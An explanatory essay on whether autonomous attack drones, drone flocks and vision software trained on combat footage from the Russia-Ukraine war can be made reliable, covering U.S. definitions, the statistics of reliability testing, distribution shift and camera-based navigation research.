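# Can Autonomous Drone Flocks and Weapons Trained on Combat Data Be Made Reliable?

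## What these weapons do and what it means to call them reliable

Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry a weapon or serve as one. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, most are small, cheap and single-use. A pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone and its explosive charge into the target. Soldiers call these first-person-view (FPV) drones. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides.

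Manufacturers have begun to hand parts of the pilot's job to software on the drone. Ukraine's forces started buying 10,000 drones with such software in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. That is about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. Companies train much of this software on pictures of the war, and some are trying to make drones fly and attack in coordinated groups. How reliable these weapons are depends on which parts of the job the software does and on what "reliable" means. People who write about these weapons use the word in at least three ways.

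### One mission from launch to strike

Hitting one target with one FPV drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming readouts, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

CSIS reconstructs a typical mission from two widely used Ukrainian guidance products. The pilot takes off and flies the drone by hand towards the target area. If interference disrupts the signal, one of the products lets the pilot set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it has passed through. Over the target area, the pilot searches the video, visually confirms the target and flips a switch. In The Fourth Law's product, a red square then appears around the vehicle and the onboard software takes over the flying. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame, another works the flight controls, and a neural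 network keeps updating the target's outline as it moves. With the other product, VGI-9, the pilot can still make small corrections if the link is working. Without a link, the software completes the attack alone. The drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily the part the pilot would have chosen.

The table compares this mission with one that a pilot flies by hand to the end and one in which no person picks the target.

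| Step | Remote control | Terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to launch, and where | Person | Person | Person |
| Fly to the area | Person | Person, with some help from software | Person or software |
| Find possible targets | Person | Person, sometimes with help from software | Software |
| Choose the target | Person | Person | Software |
| Fly the last approach | Person | Software | Software |
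| Call off the attack | Person, while the link lasts | Person, if the link lasts and the design allows it | Person, if the link lasts and the design allows it |

These steps are moved on board mostly because the radio link is weak. Electronic warfare, the jamming or falsifying of radio and satellite signals, can drown out the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Armies often place jammers next to the vehicles most worth attacking, so the link tends to fail during the final approach, when steering matters most. Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that jamming by their own side also frequently disrupted Ukrainian aircraft. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block radio signals too.

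Even a clear link can be slow. CSIS puts the delay at two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres, so a pilot steering by the delayed video aims at a place the truck has left. Software on the drone works from the current picture and needs no link.

Onboard guidance is worth having because the drone can still hit the truck if jamming cuts the link after the switch. But the pilot, who might have noticed that the drone was heading for the wrong truck, can then no longer stop it.

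### What "autonomous" covers

Under remote control, a person makes every steering decision. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone through its last approach to a target, usually one that a person has chosen. Ukrainian sources call this "last-mile" guidance, but *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of weapon that the phrase covers. Some make the final choice of target themselves, within limits that people set beforehand. Certain anti-ship missiles, for example, can pick one vessel out of a group. Others use the software as a fallback, so that a drone that loses contact with its operator can still complete the attack.

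If a drone of the fallback kind loses its target as well as its link, it might fly on and crash somewhere harmless, or it might look for something else that resembles a target. In the second case it becomes a different kind of weapon, one that chooses its own target. The U.S. Department of Defense recognised this problem early, and its 2012 rules required designers to make sure that a drone of this sort, once out of contact, would not pick new targets that no authorised person had selected.

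Automatic target recognition is a separate function, in which software detects objects in sensor data, classifies them and tracks them. CSIS describes a product from the Ukrainian company ZIR System that sorts what its camera picks up into classes that include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. A drone with this function can still leave every choice to the pilot, who sees labelled boxes on the screen and picks one or none.

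The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes systems that an operator can watch and override, as long as they don't need the operator in order to attack.

The Directive also defines semi-autonomous weapon systems, which are intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It explicitly places terminal guidance in this category. A "specific" group is one such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, while a model of tank is too general to count.

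One of the two definitions depends on what a weapon *can* do and the other on what it is *intended* to do, so a single weapon can meet both. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The article concludes that a weapon's category depends partly on the choice to let it act. That seems right, and it matters for reliability because an army can change that choice much faster than it can test the consequences.

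The American definition is also very wide. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat it as the standard view, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share in substance. They point out that it covers decades-old types of missile interceptor and even landmines, which the Directive then excludes from its scope. They also object that the word "can" leaves out a weapon that is temporarily broken, and would add "if properly functioning". In 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on similar wording for *lethal* autonomous weapons, with the added condition that the attack results in loss of life. The White House ordered in June 2026 that the Directive be updated within 90 days, but Lundgren and Wood were still using the 2023 text in November.

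Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of "autonomous". CSIS notes that its military uses the word interchangeably with "unmanned", or for any drone with some basic navigation or targeting software. In the same study, CSIS uses the phrase "fully autonomous strike" for a drone whose pilot has just picked the target by hand, which under the Directive is a semi-autonomous weapon. In its 2026 paper, CSIS states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. When a company or ministry reports that its autonomous drones work well, readers therefore need to know which step of the mission the software performed.

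A flock, which most sources call a "swarm", is a group of drones that adjust to one another in flight without a separate pilot for each. A group can be a flock regardless of who or what picks its targets. It might only take photographs, or attack only what an operator has marked. Fifty FPV drones flown by fifty pilots are not a flock. Coordination also creates its own problems. Wood and colleagues ask how an armed drone will behave once it loses contact with the rest of its group, a question that does not arise for a drone flying alone.

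### Small networks on cheap chips

The software on these drones is mostly a small neural network that takes in a frame of video and returns boxes around objects, with their class labels and positions. The network has to be small because live video arrives at 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels, and a chip cheap enough to destroy with the drone has only about a thirtieth of a second to process each frame. Ukrainian companies therefore train small models on small sets of images and retrain them often, according to CSIS.

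Language models have military uses, such as summarising intercepted messages and drafting reports, but their weaknesses differ from those of vision networks. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of "AI" often don't apply to another, and they would like people to avoid the term where possible. A language model can invent a quotation, while a vision network can label a tractor "tank", or its tracking box can slide from a moving truck to the shadow beside it. The rapid progress of large models is also little guide to whether a small one can find a truck in fog.

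### Reliability and related terms

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does what it is meant to do, under stated conditions, for a stated time or mission. In symbols:

R = P(success | stated conditions, stated mission)

A weapon's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose a drone's software tracks a parked truck until impact in 90 of 100 daylight attacks. Those flights support a claim about parked trucks in daylight, but they don't show how well the software would track moving trucks at dusk.

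The definition of the mission matters just as much, because a hit rate is the share of attempts that strike the intended target, and an attempt can start at launch or at lock-on. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, 60 lock on to a target, and 48 of those hit it. The guidance software has succeeded 80 per cent of the time (48 of 60) and the mission 48 per cent of the time (48 of 100). Both figures are hit rates, and an advertiser would probably print the higher one.

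Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those of training or testing. The American company Skydio designed its older reconnaissance drone, the X2, to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no jamming. Skydio told CSIS that in Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming broke the drone's communications and cut its range.

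The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which testers have shown a system to work and in which its owner permits its use. Skydio's drones, for example, can navigate without satellite signals by measuring how the view from their cameras shifts. At first this worked only below 30 metres, because from higher up there were too few distinct features on the ground to follow. A flight at 100 metres was therefore outside the envelope, however well the drone performed at 20. Later work raised the limit to 300 metres.

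Distribution shift is the statistical term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Early in the 2022 invasion, a group of Ukrainian volunteers, who later became an AI team in the Ministry of Defence, trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in video from fixed roadside cameras. The models became much less useful after the Russian army withdrew from northern Ukraine, because columns no longer drove down the highways and the important footage now came from drones, with new angles, new resolutions and objects of every size. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings among the main new risks of weapons that use AI for targeting.

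A large training set does not by itself make a weapon reliable. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace advertises an anti-tank missile whose software was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames, played as film, would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours, and they doubt that it is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen still pictures can hold far more variety than ten hours of continuous video, and they concede that the firm probably chose its frames with care. But the advertised number does not show how varied the frames are, and a million pictures of tanks in summer would do little to help software recognize tanks under snow.

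A false positive is an object that the software wrongly identifies as a target, such as a civilian minivan that it labels as a military truck. Rates of false positives are easy to misread. CSIS reports that Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles, has a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent, but does not specify what that is a percentage of. The ambiguity may not matter much for a warning system, but it would for a weapon. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are tanks, and recognises all 10. If 1.6 per cent is the share of its alarms that are false, nearly every alarm is a real tank. If it is the share of harmless vehicles that set off an alarm, the software will flag about 16 of the other 990, and most of its alarms will be false.

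A shared failure occurs when many drones fail from a single cause, such as an error in the software they all run. If ten drones each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they fail because they all use a neural network that cannot handle fog, the chance may be close to one in ten. This can happen to any drones that carry the same model, even if they do not fly as a flock.

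### Three questions in one word

Engineers who call a drone reliable often mean that it reaches the target it has locked on to. This is the easiest sense to measure, because they can count hits and misses.

A commander, a lawyer, or a family living near the front has more reason to ask whether the drone attacks only what its user intended. The U.S. Department of Defense calls this failure an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Measuring it requires a record of every vehicle and person that the drone flew past and should have left alone, not just a count of hits, and few people keep such a record.

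The two aims can also conflict, since a weapon could avoid hitting the wrong thing by never firing. The Directive explicitly rules out achieving the lowest possible risk this way. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

A weapon can hit every target it selects and still fail to do what its users intended. In a scenario from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance finds a particular formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade sends a group of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover, so the software searches the area for individual tanks. To extend the scenario, suppose it finds six tanks, and six drones lock on and hit them all. An engineer counting hits would call this a perfect score, but two of the tanks never belonged to the formation,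 and one of those two is a captured vehicle with the brigade's own soldiers inside. The sensors and locks all worked, but the brigade had chosen one group of tanks and the software was searching for any tank. The weapon's category also changed during the mission, because an attack on one specific group, which counts as semi-autonomous, became a search for anything of the right type.

The third sense of reliability is predictability, or whether the user can tell in advance what the drone will do. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) writes that ideally AI "should do what we expect it to do", and for reasons that people can understand. A drone can be predictable without being reliable in the other two senses, or the reverse. One that always loses its target in fog is unreliable in fog but predictable, so a sensible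 crew will keep it on the ground. Another might have a better average, succeeding 95 times in 100, but if nobody can say what the five failures have in common, its crew has no way of avoiding them.

It is still an open legal question whether a good average can make up for that. *AI, the Box, and the Black*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, asks whether test results are enough to justify using a system whose outcomes nobody can explain, or whether the lack of an explanation makes the system unlawful. Wood and colleagues raise nearly the same three concerns, naming reliability, predictability and mistakes in targeting as the main problems of "last-mile" weapons. A drone maker's hit rate is evidence about only one of these problems.

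The evidence on these questions is of very different kinds. Statisticians can calculate how much testing is needed to support a given claim of reliability. Researchers measure in laboratories how well navigation and recognition work when light, weather or terrain changes, and they fly unarmed flocks outdoors. Armies and manufacturers publish combat hit rates, which are usually far higher with terminal guidance than without it, but they choose which attempts to count. Investigators have reconstructed a few incidents in which a drone may have attacked without an operator. Developers describe how they retrain their models on new footage, and governments have written rules for testing and supervising the resulting weapons.

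## What statistics can prove before a weapon is used

A drone that fails once in every hundred attacks will usually succeed in its first ten. A short run of successes is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and statisticians can calculate how long a run must be to rule out a given failure rate. A few dozen flights may be enough for missed targets, but the number quickly rises into the thousands for attacks on the wrong object. War also undermines the assumptions behind the calculation.

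### Counting trials without a failure

Let p be the chance that the weapon fails in any one trial. The chance that it succeeds is 1 − p, and the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, a run of 100 successes has a 37 per cent chance of happening, so nobody should read much into one. By convention, testers ask for a run so long that a weapon with failure rate p would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

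(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A tester who completes the run can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p. This means that a weapon with a failure rate of p or higher would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The probability that this weapon's failure rate is below p is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

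These numbers are minimums because they assume the drone never fails during the test. If it fails once, the tester needs 473 trials rather than 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. A company that shows buyers 20 perfect attacks has ruled out only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

### Which failure rate matters

An army might accept a cheap drone that misses one target in five. It can rule out a higher miss rate with 14 test flights that all hit, or a few dozen if some miss, so this kind of reliability takes little testing to show. Showing that a drone rarely attacks the wrong object takes more testing, because a drone that searches for its own targets may pass many harmless vehicles for each one it should attack.

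Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. It looks at 1,000 vehicles on a road behind the front, of which 20 are military. It flags 18 of the 20, along with about 20 of the 980 civilian vehicles, so only about 48 per cent of its flags are right. Closer to the front, 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. There the same detector flags 450 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, and about 98 per cent of its flags are right. In general,

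share of flags that are right = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

where s is the share of military vehicles that the detector finds, f is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, and b is the base rate, the share of all the vehicles that are military. A manufacturer can measure s and f before selling the detector, but b depends on where the army flies it and changes as soon as a column leaves or refugees arrive.

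If half the flags are wrong, that is a nuisance for a pilot who checks each one, but a weapon that attacks whatever it flags will make half its attacks on civilians. For 95 per cent of the flags on the first road to be right, the most the detector could wrongly flag is slightly less than one civilian vehicle in 1,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, testers would have to run it on about 3,100 civilian vehicles without a false flag.

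The acceptable error rate is still lower when an army uses many drones. Suppose it sends out 10,000 drones that choose their own targets, and each passes 20 civilian vehicles. Even if the software wrongly attacks only one vehicle in 10,000, the army should expect about 20 such attacks. Supporting that error rate takes 29,956 trials without an error.

Testers can run the software on recorded video instead of making a flight for each of these trials. But they have to count each vehicle, not each frame, as one trial. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 pictures of a van, and if the software mistakes the van for a truck in one, it will probably do so in most of the others.

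A weapon's test records also need to separate missed targets from attacks on the wrong ones. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) imagined a safety monitor in a driverless car that works perfectly for a very long time and then fails once. They calculated how many more correct decisions it must make before an assessor can be as confident as before. That number could be about a thousand times larger when the assessor recorded false alarms and missed dangers separately than when the assessor counted both as "failures". With weaker starting evidence, no number of further successes was enough. A strike log that lists only hits and misses also mixes the two kinds of error, since it can put a missed tank and an attacked minivan in the same column.

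### Where testing runs out

Engineers in other fields faced this problem long before drones used neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines systems such as aircraft controls, for which designers have traditionally demanded failure probabilities as low as one in a billion. For a ten-hour flight, that standard means one failure every ten billion hours on average. Testers would have to run one copy of the system for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies at once for about 114 years, before they could expect to see a failure.

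Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input had fallen from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine their outputs by vote. This works only if the versions fail on different inputs. In a test of 27 versions on a million cases, they failed together far more often than chance would predict. Two neural networks trained on the same combat footage might well fail together too, and the assumption that failures are independent matters even more for groups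 of drones.

Butler and Finelli concluded that developers must either lower the reliability requirement or give up on confirming by experiment that it has been met. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

The best-known version of the argument concerns driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the formula above to calculate that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To show that the cars were 20 per cent better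 than people, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

Their results for more common events are much less discouraging. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months. Rarer failures take more testing to measure, and a drone that misses one target in ten fails far more often than an aircraft's controls. The million-year figures apply only to claims that a weapon almost never attacks the wrong thing. Drones often need less testing than cars or aircraft, but the assumptions behind the calculations are much less secure.

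### How war breaks the assumptions

The formula requires independent trials. Suppose a company makes 300 flights, ten a day for 30 days, and none fails. If each day's weather and light determine whether all ten flights succeed or all ten fail, the company effectively has only 30 trials. It can then rule out failure rates above about 10 per cent, whereas 300 independent flights would have ruled out rates above about 1 per cent.

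Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can weaken the evidence from a long failure-free record. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that as failure-free tests accumulate, the confidence they justify eventually starts to fall. Salako and Muhammad found the same pattern for their safety monitor. They explain that a very long run without failures may mean that the software is good, but it may also mean that conditions stayed easy throughout. A few scattered failures can be better evidence of reliability than none, because they make it less likely that the software faced only easy conditions.

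The trials must also match the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the mix of situations a system will encounter. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure rate as the total probability, under that profile, of all the situations in which the system fails. The failure rate can therefore rise without any change to the software if hard situations become more common, as may happen when a unit moves to a new sector of the front or the first snow falls.

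An enemy also has a reason to make hard situations more common. Suppose a drone fails only in one unusual situation, which accounts for one test in 1,000. If the enemy discovers the weakness and creates that situation in half of all attacks, the failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to appear about once in 5,000 years of operation. They note that fixing such bugs may do little for a car's safety, since almost nobody will ever encounter them. That reasoning fails when an enemy is looking for them. Even a large random sample of past conditions can't show how often an enemy will exploit a weakness, because it measures only how often the weakness came up by chance.

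Finally, the system must stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testers to use the same version of the software that their reliability claim covers, and Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant updates or changes of environment. Retraining changes the numbers inside a neural network, and so changes its behaviour on pictures it used to handle correctly. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials then goes back to zero. A company that retrained its model once a month would need about 100 failure-free trials a day to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent before the next retraining.

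Addressing either of the last two problems makes the other worse. When conditions shift, the company has to retrain the model to keep up, but it loses most of its test evidence each time. If it leaves the model alone, the evidence still applies, but only to conditions that may no longer exist.

### A bound on error in new conditions

Machine-learning theorists have asked how badly a model can do when it moves from one setting to another. The standard answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the setting that supplied the training data the source domain and the one where somebody uses the model the target domain. "Target" here has nothing to do with what a weapon attacks. For a model h that sorts things into two classes, such as military and civilian, they proved that

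ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + 4√[(2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

with probability at least 1 − δ. The left side, ε_T(h), is the error rate in the new domain, which is what a commander would like to know.

The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error rate in the old domain. A company can estimate it with labelled pictures it kept out of training.

The divergence, d, measures how different the two domains are for models of the same family as h. Two models from the family may disagree more often on pictures from one domain than on pictures from the other. The largest such gap between the two rates, over all possible pairs of models, is ½d. Ben-David and colleagues chose this measure because researchers can estimate it without knowing what is in the pictures. In practice, they can train a model to tell old pictures from new ones. The domains are close if it can't, but if it always can, ½d may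 be as high as 1, and the bound then allows an error rate of 100 per cent. Snow on the ground is enough to tell winter pictures from summer ones, so ½d can be very large even if the detector recognises tanks equally well in both seasons.

The square root is a penalty for estimating d from a sample of m pictures per domain. It grows with v, the VC dimension, a standard measure of the model family's flexibility. For a family with a VC dimension of 1,000, far less flexible than a modern vision network, reducing the penalty below 0.1 takes roughly 60 million pictures from each domain.

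The last term, λ, is the combined error, over both domains, of the best single model in the family. If λ is large, no one model does well on both domains, and training on the old one cannot be expected to produce a good model for the new one. This could happen if an army started using a type of pickup truck that previously only civilians had tended to drive, so that the same picture needed a different label. Estimating λ requires labelled pictures from the new domain. On a battlefield, somebody must therefore find out what each vehicle was, including those that the drone destroyed or never noticed.

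Every term after the first is hard to obtain in war. The new domain is next week's battlefield, which nobody has pictures of yet. Even later, the surviving footage may not be a fair sample, because it comes from places where drones flew and could transmit or store video. If the enemy changes its behaviour in response to the drones, the domain also changes while the company is measuring it.

The bound is only an upper limit on error, so a model may do much better than it guarantees. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks to classify aerial scenes and tested them on the same kinds of scene in two other image collections. Accuracy fell from 97–99 per cent to 84–93 per cent. The loss was serious but not a collapse, though nobody in the experiment was trying to fool the networks, as people do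 when they camouflage vehicles.

A drone that detected it had left familiar conditions could hand back control or break off, but Almansour and Tonguz found that detecting this is difficult too. They tried six methods that judge one picture at a time. In the main comparison, these methods had false-positive rates of 83 to 88 per cent when set to a true-positive rate of 95 per cent. A drone that broke off at every such alarm would rarely finish a mission. Methods that compare a batch of 16 to 64 pictures with the training data generally did better, but a drone must first collect the batch. At 30 frames a second, it could collect 64 in about two seconds, but they would all show nearly the same scene.

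### What the replies recover

Engineers have proposed several ways to learn more from limited testing without running millions of trials, and each depends on its own assumption.

The simplest formula assumes that nothing is known about the weapon beforehand, but its designers usually know something. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to use such prior evidence cautiously. The assessor states only one belief, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below this goal", and the method then assumes the worst case consistent with that belief. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the driverless cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

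By the same formula, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure that a drone's failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent needs 83 clean flights, instead of 299, to reach 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent sure needs 569. The reduction in flights therefore depends entirely on whether the initial 90 per cent confidence is justified. In a car, that confidence might come from a simple backup system without machine learning that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can check such a system by conventional means. A drone can also have simple safeguards, such as a limit on where it may attack, but no equally simple device can check whether an object inside that area is a tank or a tractor.

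Prior evidence can also reduce the testing needed after retraining. If an assessor is certain that a new version is no worse than the old one, all the old version's miles still count. In the 2020 study, the old version needed 69 million miles. For the new version, an assessor who was 99 per cent sure it was no worse needed another 19 million, and one who was 80 per cent sure needed another 170 million. Few developers could honestly claim to be 99 per cent sure that a hastily retrained network is no worse in any relevant condition.

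Testers can also run a set of trials in each condition instead of waiting for conditions to turn up. Suppose a drone fails in 1 per cent of attacks on clear ground and 20 per cent of attacks in snow. If 5 per cent of attacks take place in snow, the overall failure rate is about 2 per cent, and if 60 per cent do, it is about 12 per cent. An army that knows the rate for each condition can recalculate the overall rate when the season changes, without new tests, and can decide when not to fly the drone.

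This assumes that the testers have chosen the right categories and know how common each will be. The categories also multiply quickly. Five kinds of light, five of weather, four of terrain and six types of vehicle make 600 combinations, and testing each one 299 times would take 179,400 trials. Zhao and colleagues (2025) add that covering every category on a list does not show how much risk remains, because a measure of which situations have been tried does not translate directly into an estimate of overall safety. They find that neither chosen scenarios nor random sampling is always better. For weapons, chosen scenarios have the clear advantage that testers can include tactics an enemy might use but has not yet tried.

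Simulators can run millions of trials at almost no cost, but they test a drone only in a simulated world. Two recent papers show how a small number of real trials can correct for the difference between simulation and reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a drone succeeds in 95 per cent of 10,000 simulated attacks. Testers then recreate 50 real attacks in the simulator, where the drone succeeds 48 times, compared with 43 in reality. The simulator overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 85 per cent. The method also gives a valid margin of error, which is narrow if simulated and real results tend to agree case by case. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) also aims for tighter guarantees from fewer real tests.

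Both need real trials that represent the conditions of use, so simulation reduces the number of flights needed but doesn't solve the problem of shifting conditions. Fifty real flights also can't show whether the simulator is right about a failure that happens once in 10,000 flights. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes a robotic arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on physical hardware exposed gaps. Simulating a battlefield also requires guessing what an intelligent opponent will try.

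The remaining option is to claim less. Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider vehicles that work in restricted places such as farms, where one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. With strong prior evidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support that claim. Salako and Muhammad go further and limit each claim to a narrow set of conditions, such as one version of the software driving on dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights, within a small range of speeds. A comparable claim for a drone might be that version 12 of its software hits parked armoured vehicles selected by a pilot, on open ground in daylight, at least nine times in ten. A company could support that claim with 29 hits in 29 flights.

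Such a claim is useful only if the army uses the weapon within its stated limits. A crew can check the season, light and software version before launch, but it is much harder to check whether the vehicles below still look like those in the test and whether the enemy has changed something since the last flight.

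## Experiments on navigation and target recognition

A drone that attacks without a pilot's help must determine where it is and identify what its camera is pointing at. Researchers test both abilities with recorded pictures and unarmed flights. They can change one condition, such as the weather or the covering on a vehicle, and measure how much worse the software performs.

### Estimating position from a camera

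Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its movement since the last picture and add that to its last known position. The software picks out distinctive points in the image, such as the corner of a roof, and finds them again in the next frame. It uses their shift to calculate how the camera turned and in which direction it moved. It can't calculate the distance from the images alone, because a short flight over a model village would look the same as a longer flight over a real one. Sensors that measure acceleration and rotation provide the scale needed to calculate distance. Engineers call this combination visual-inertial odometry.

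Every estimate is slightly wrong, and the next one builds on it. A heading error of one degree puts the drone 17 metres to the side after a kilometre. Acceleration errors grow faster, because the software adds up the readings once to get speed and again to get distance. A constant error b in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. The camera limits these errors only while it has distinct points to follow, so bare ground and fresh snow are a problem.

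A robot can correct the accumulated error in its position estimate, called drift, when it returns to a place it has already seen. An attack drone flies one way over new ground, so it needs an outside reference instead, usually a stored map.

*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek et al., 2025) describes a German competition in which drones had to follow a 9-kilometre course without satellite signals while staying below 25 metres. Only three of the nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres, and two of those teams' drones drifted so badly that they reached no more than two waypoints.

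The winning drone scanned its surroundings with a laser and compared the outlines of tall objects, such as trees and buildings, with public height data. Its software kept many estimates of the drone's position. It moved each estimate by the distance measured by odometry, then favoured those where the stored map resembled the scan and dropped the others. The estimates often formed several clusters, because different places looked alike, and the software then relied on the largest.

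On six competition flights of 0.9 to 1.4 kilometres, the typical error was 8 to 53 metres with odometry alone and 6 to 11 metres with the map correction. On the two flights where odometry was already within 10 metres, the correction appeared to add a metre or two of error, but the team had reconstructed the true paths by hand and could not measure such small differences. In an earlier test, the team deliberately gave the software a starting position 32 metres from the drone's true one, and the error shrank to about 4 metres after the drone passed some trees. Over open fields there was little to match, so the drone relied mostly on odometry. In some areas its compass was off by up to 30 degrees.

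Most cheap attack drones have a camera but no laser scanner, so they would have to match pictures instead. Some of the other teams tried this with satellite images, but Werner and colleagues report that it was highly unreliable so close to the ground, where roofs, walls and trees look very different than they do from above.

### Matching the view to a stored map

Picture matching usually has two steps. The software first searches the map for the few sections that most resemble the camera's view. It then pairs points in the view with points on the map and uses the height of the terrain to calculate the camera's position.

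*Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization under Low-altitude Multi-view Observation* (Ye, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested many ways of locating a drone by matching its pictures to a map, using 18,000 real pictures taken in 15 Chinese cities from heights of 30 to 300 metres. With a detailed map made from earlier drone flights, the best method placed 74.1 per cent of the pictures within 5 metres of the true position and 94.2 per cent within 20 metres. With satellite images and coarser height data, the figures fell to 18.5 and 58.5 per cent. Making the detailed map requires flying over the area first, which is difficult behind enemy lines, and shelling can soon make the map out of date.

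Random compass heading errors of about 30 degrees reduced the share within 5 metres by only 4 percentage points, but errors of about 60 degrees reduced it by 26. Slanted views were harder to place than views from straight above.

Regularly matching a drone's view to a map can stop drift from building up. *AeroMap3D* (2026) found that motion estimates alone succeeded only 14.9 per cent of the time, while a system that also used map matching succeeded every time, with an average error of 5.9 metres. The developers have not yet tested it with motion measurements from a real drone, and they list seasonal changes and outdated maps among its remaining weaknesses.

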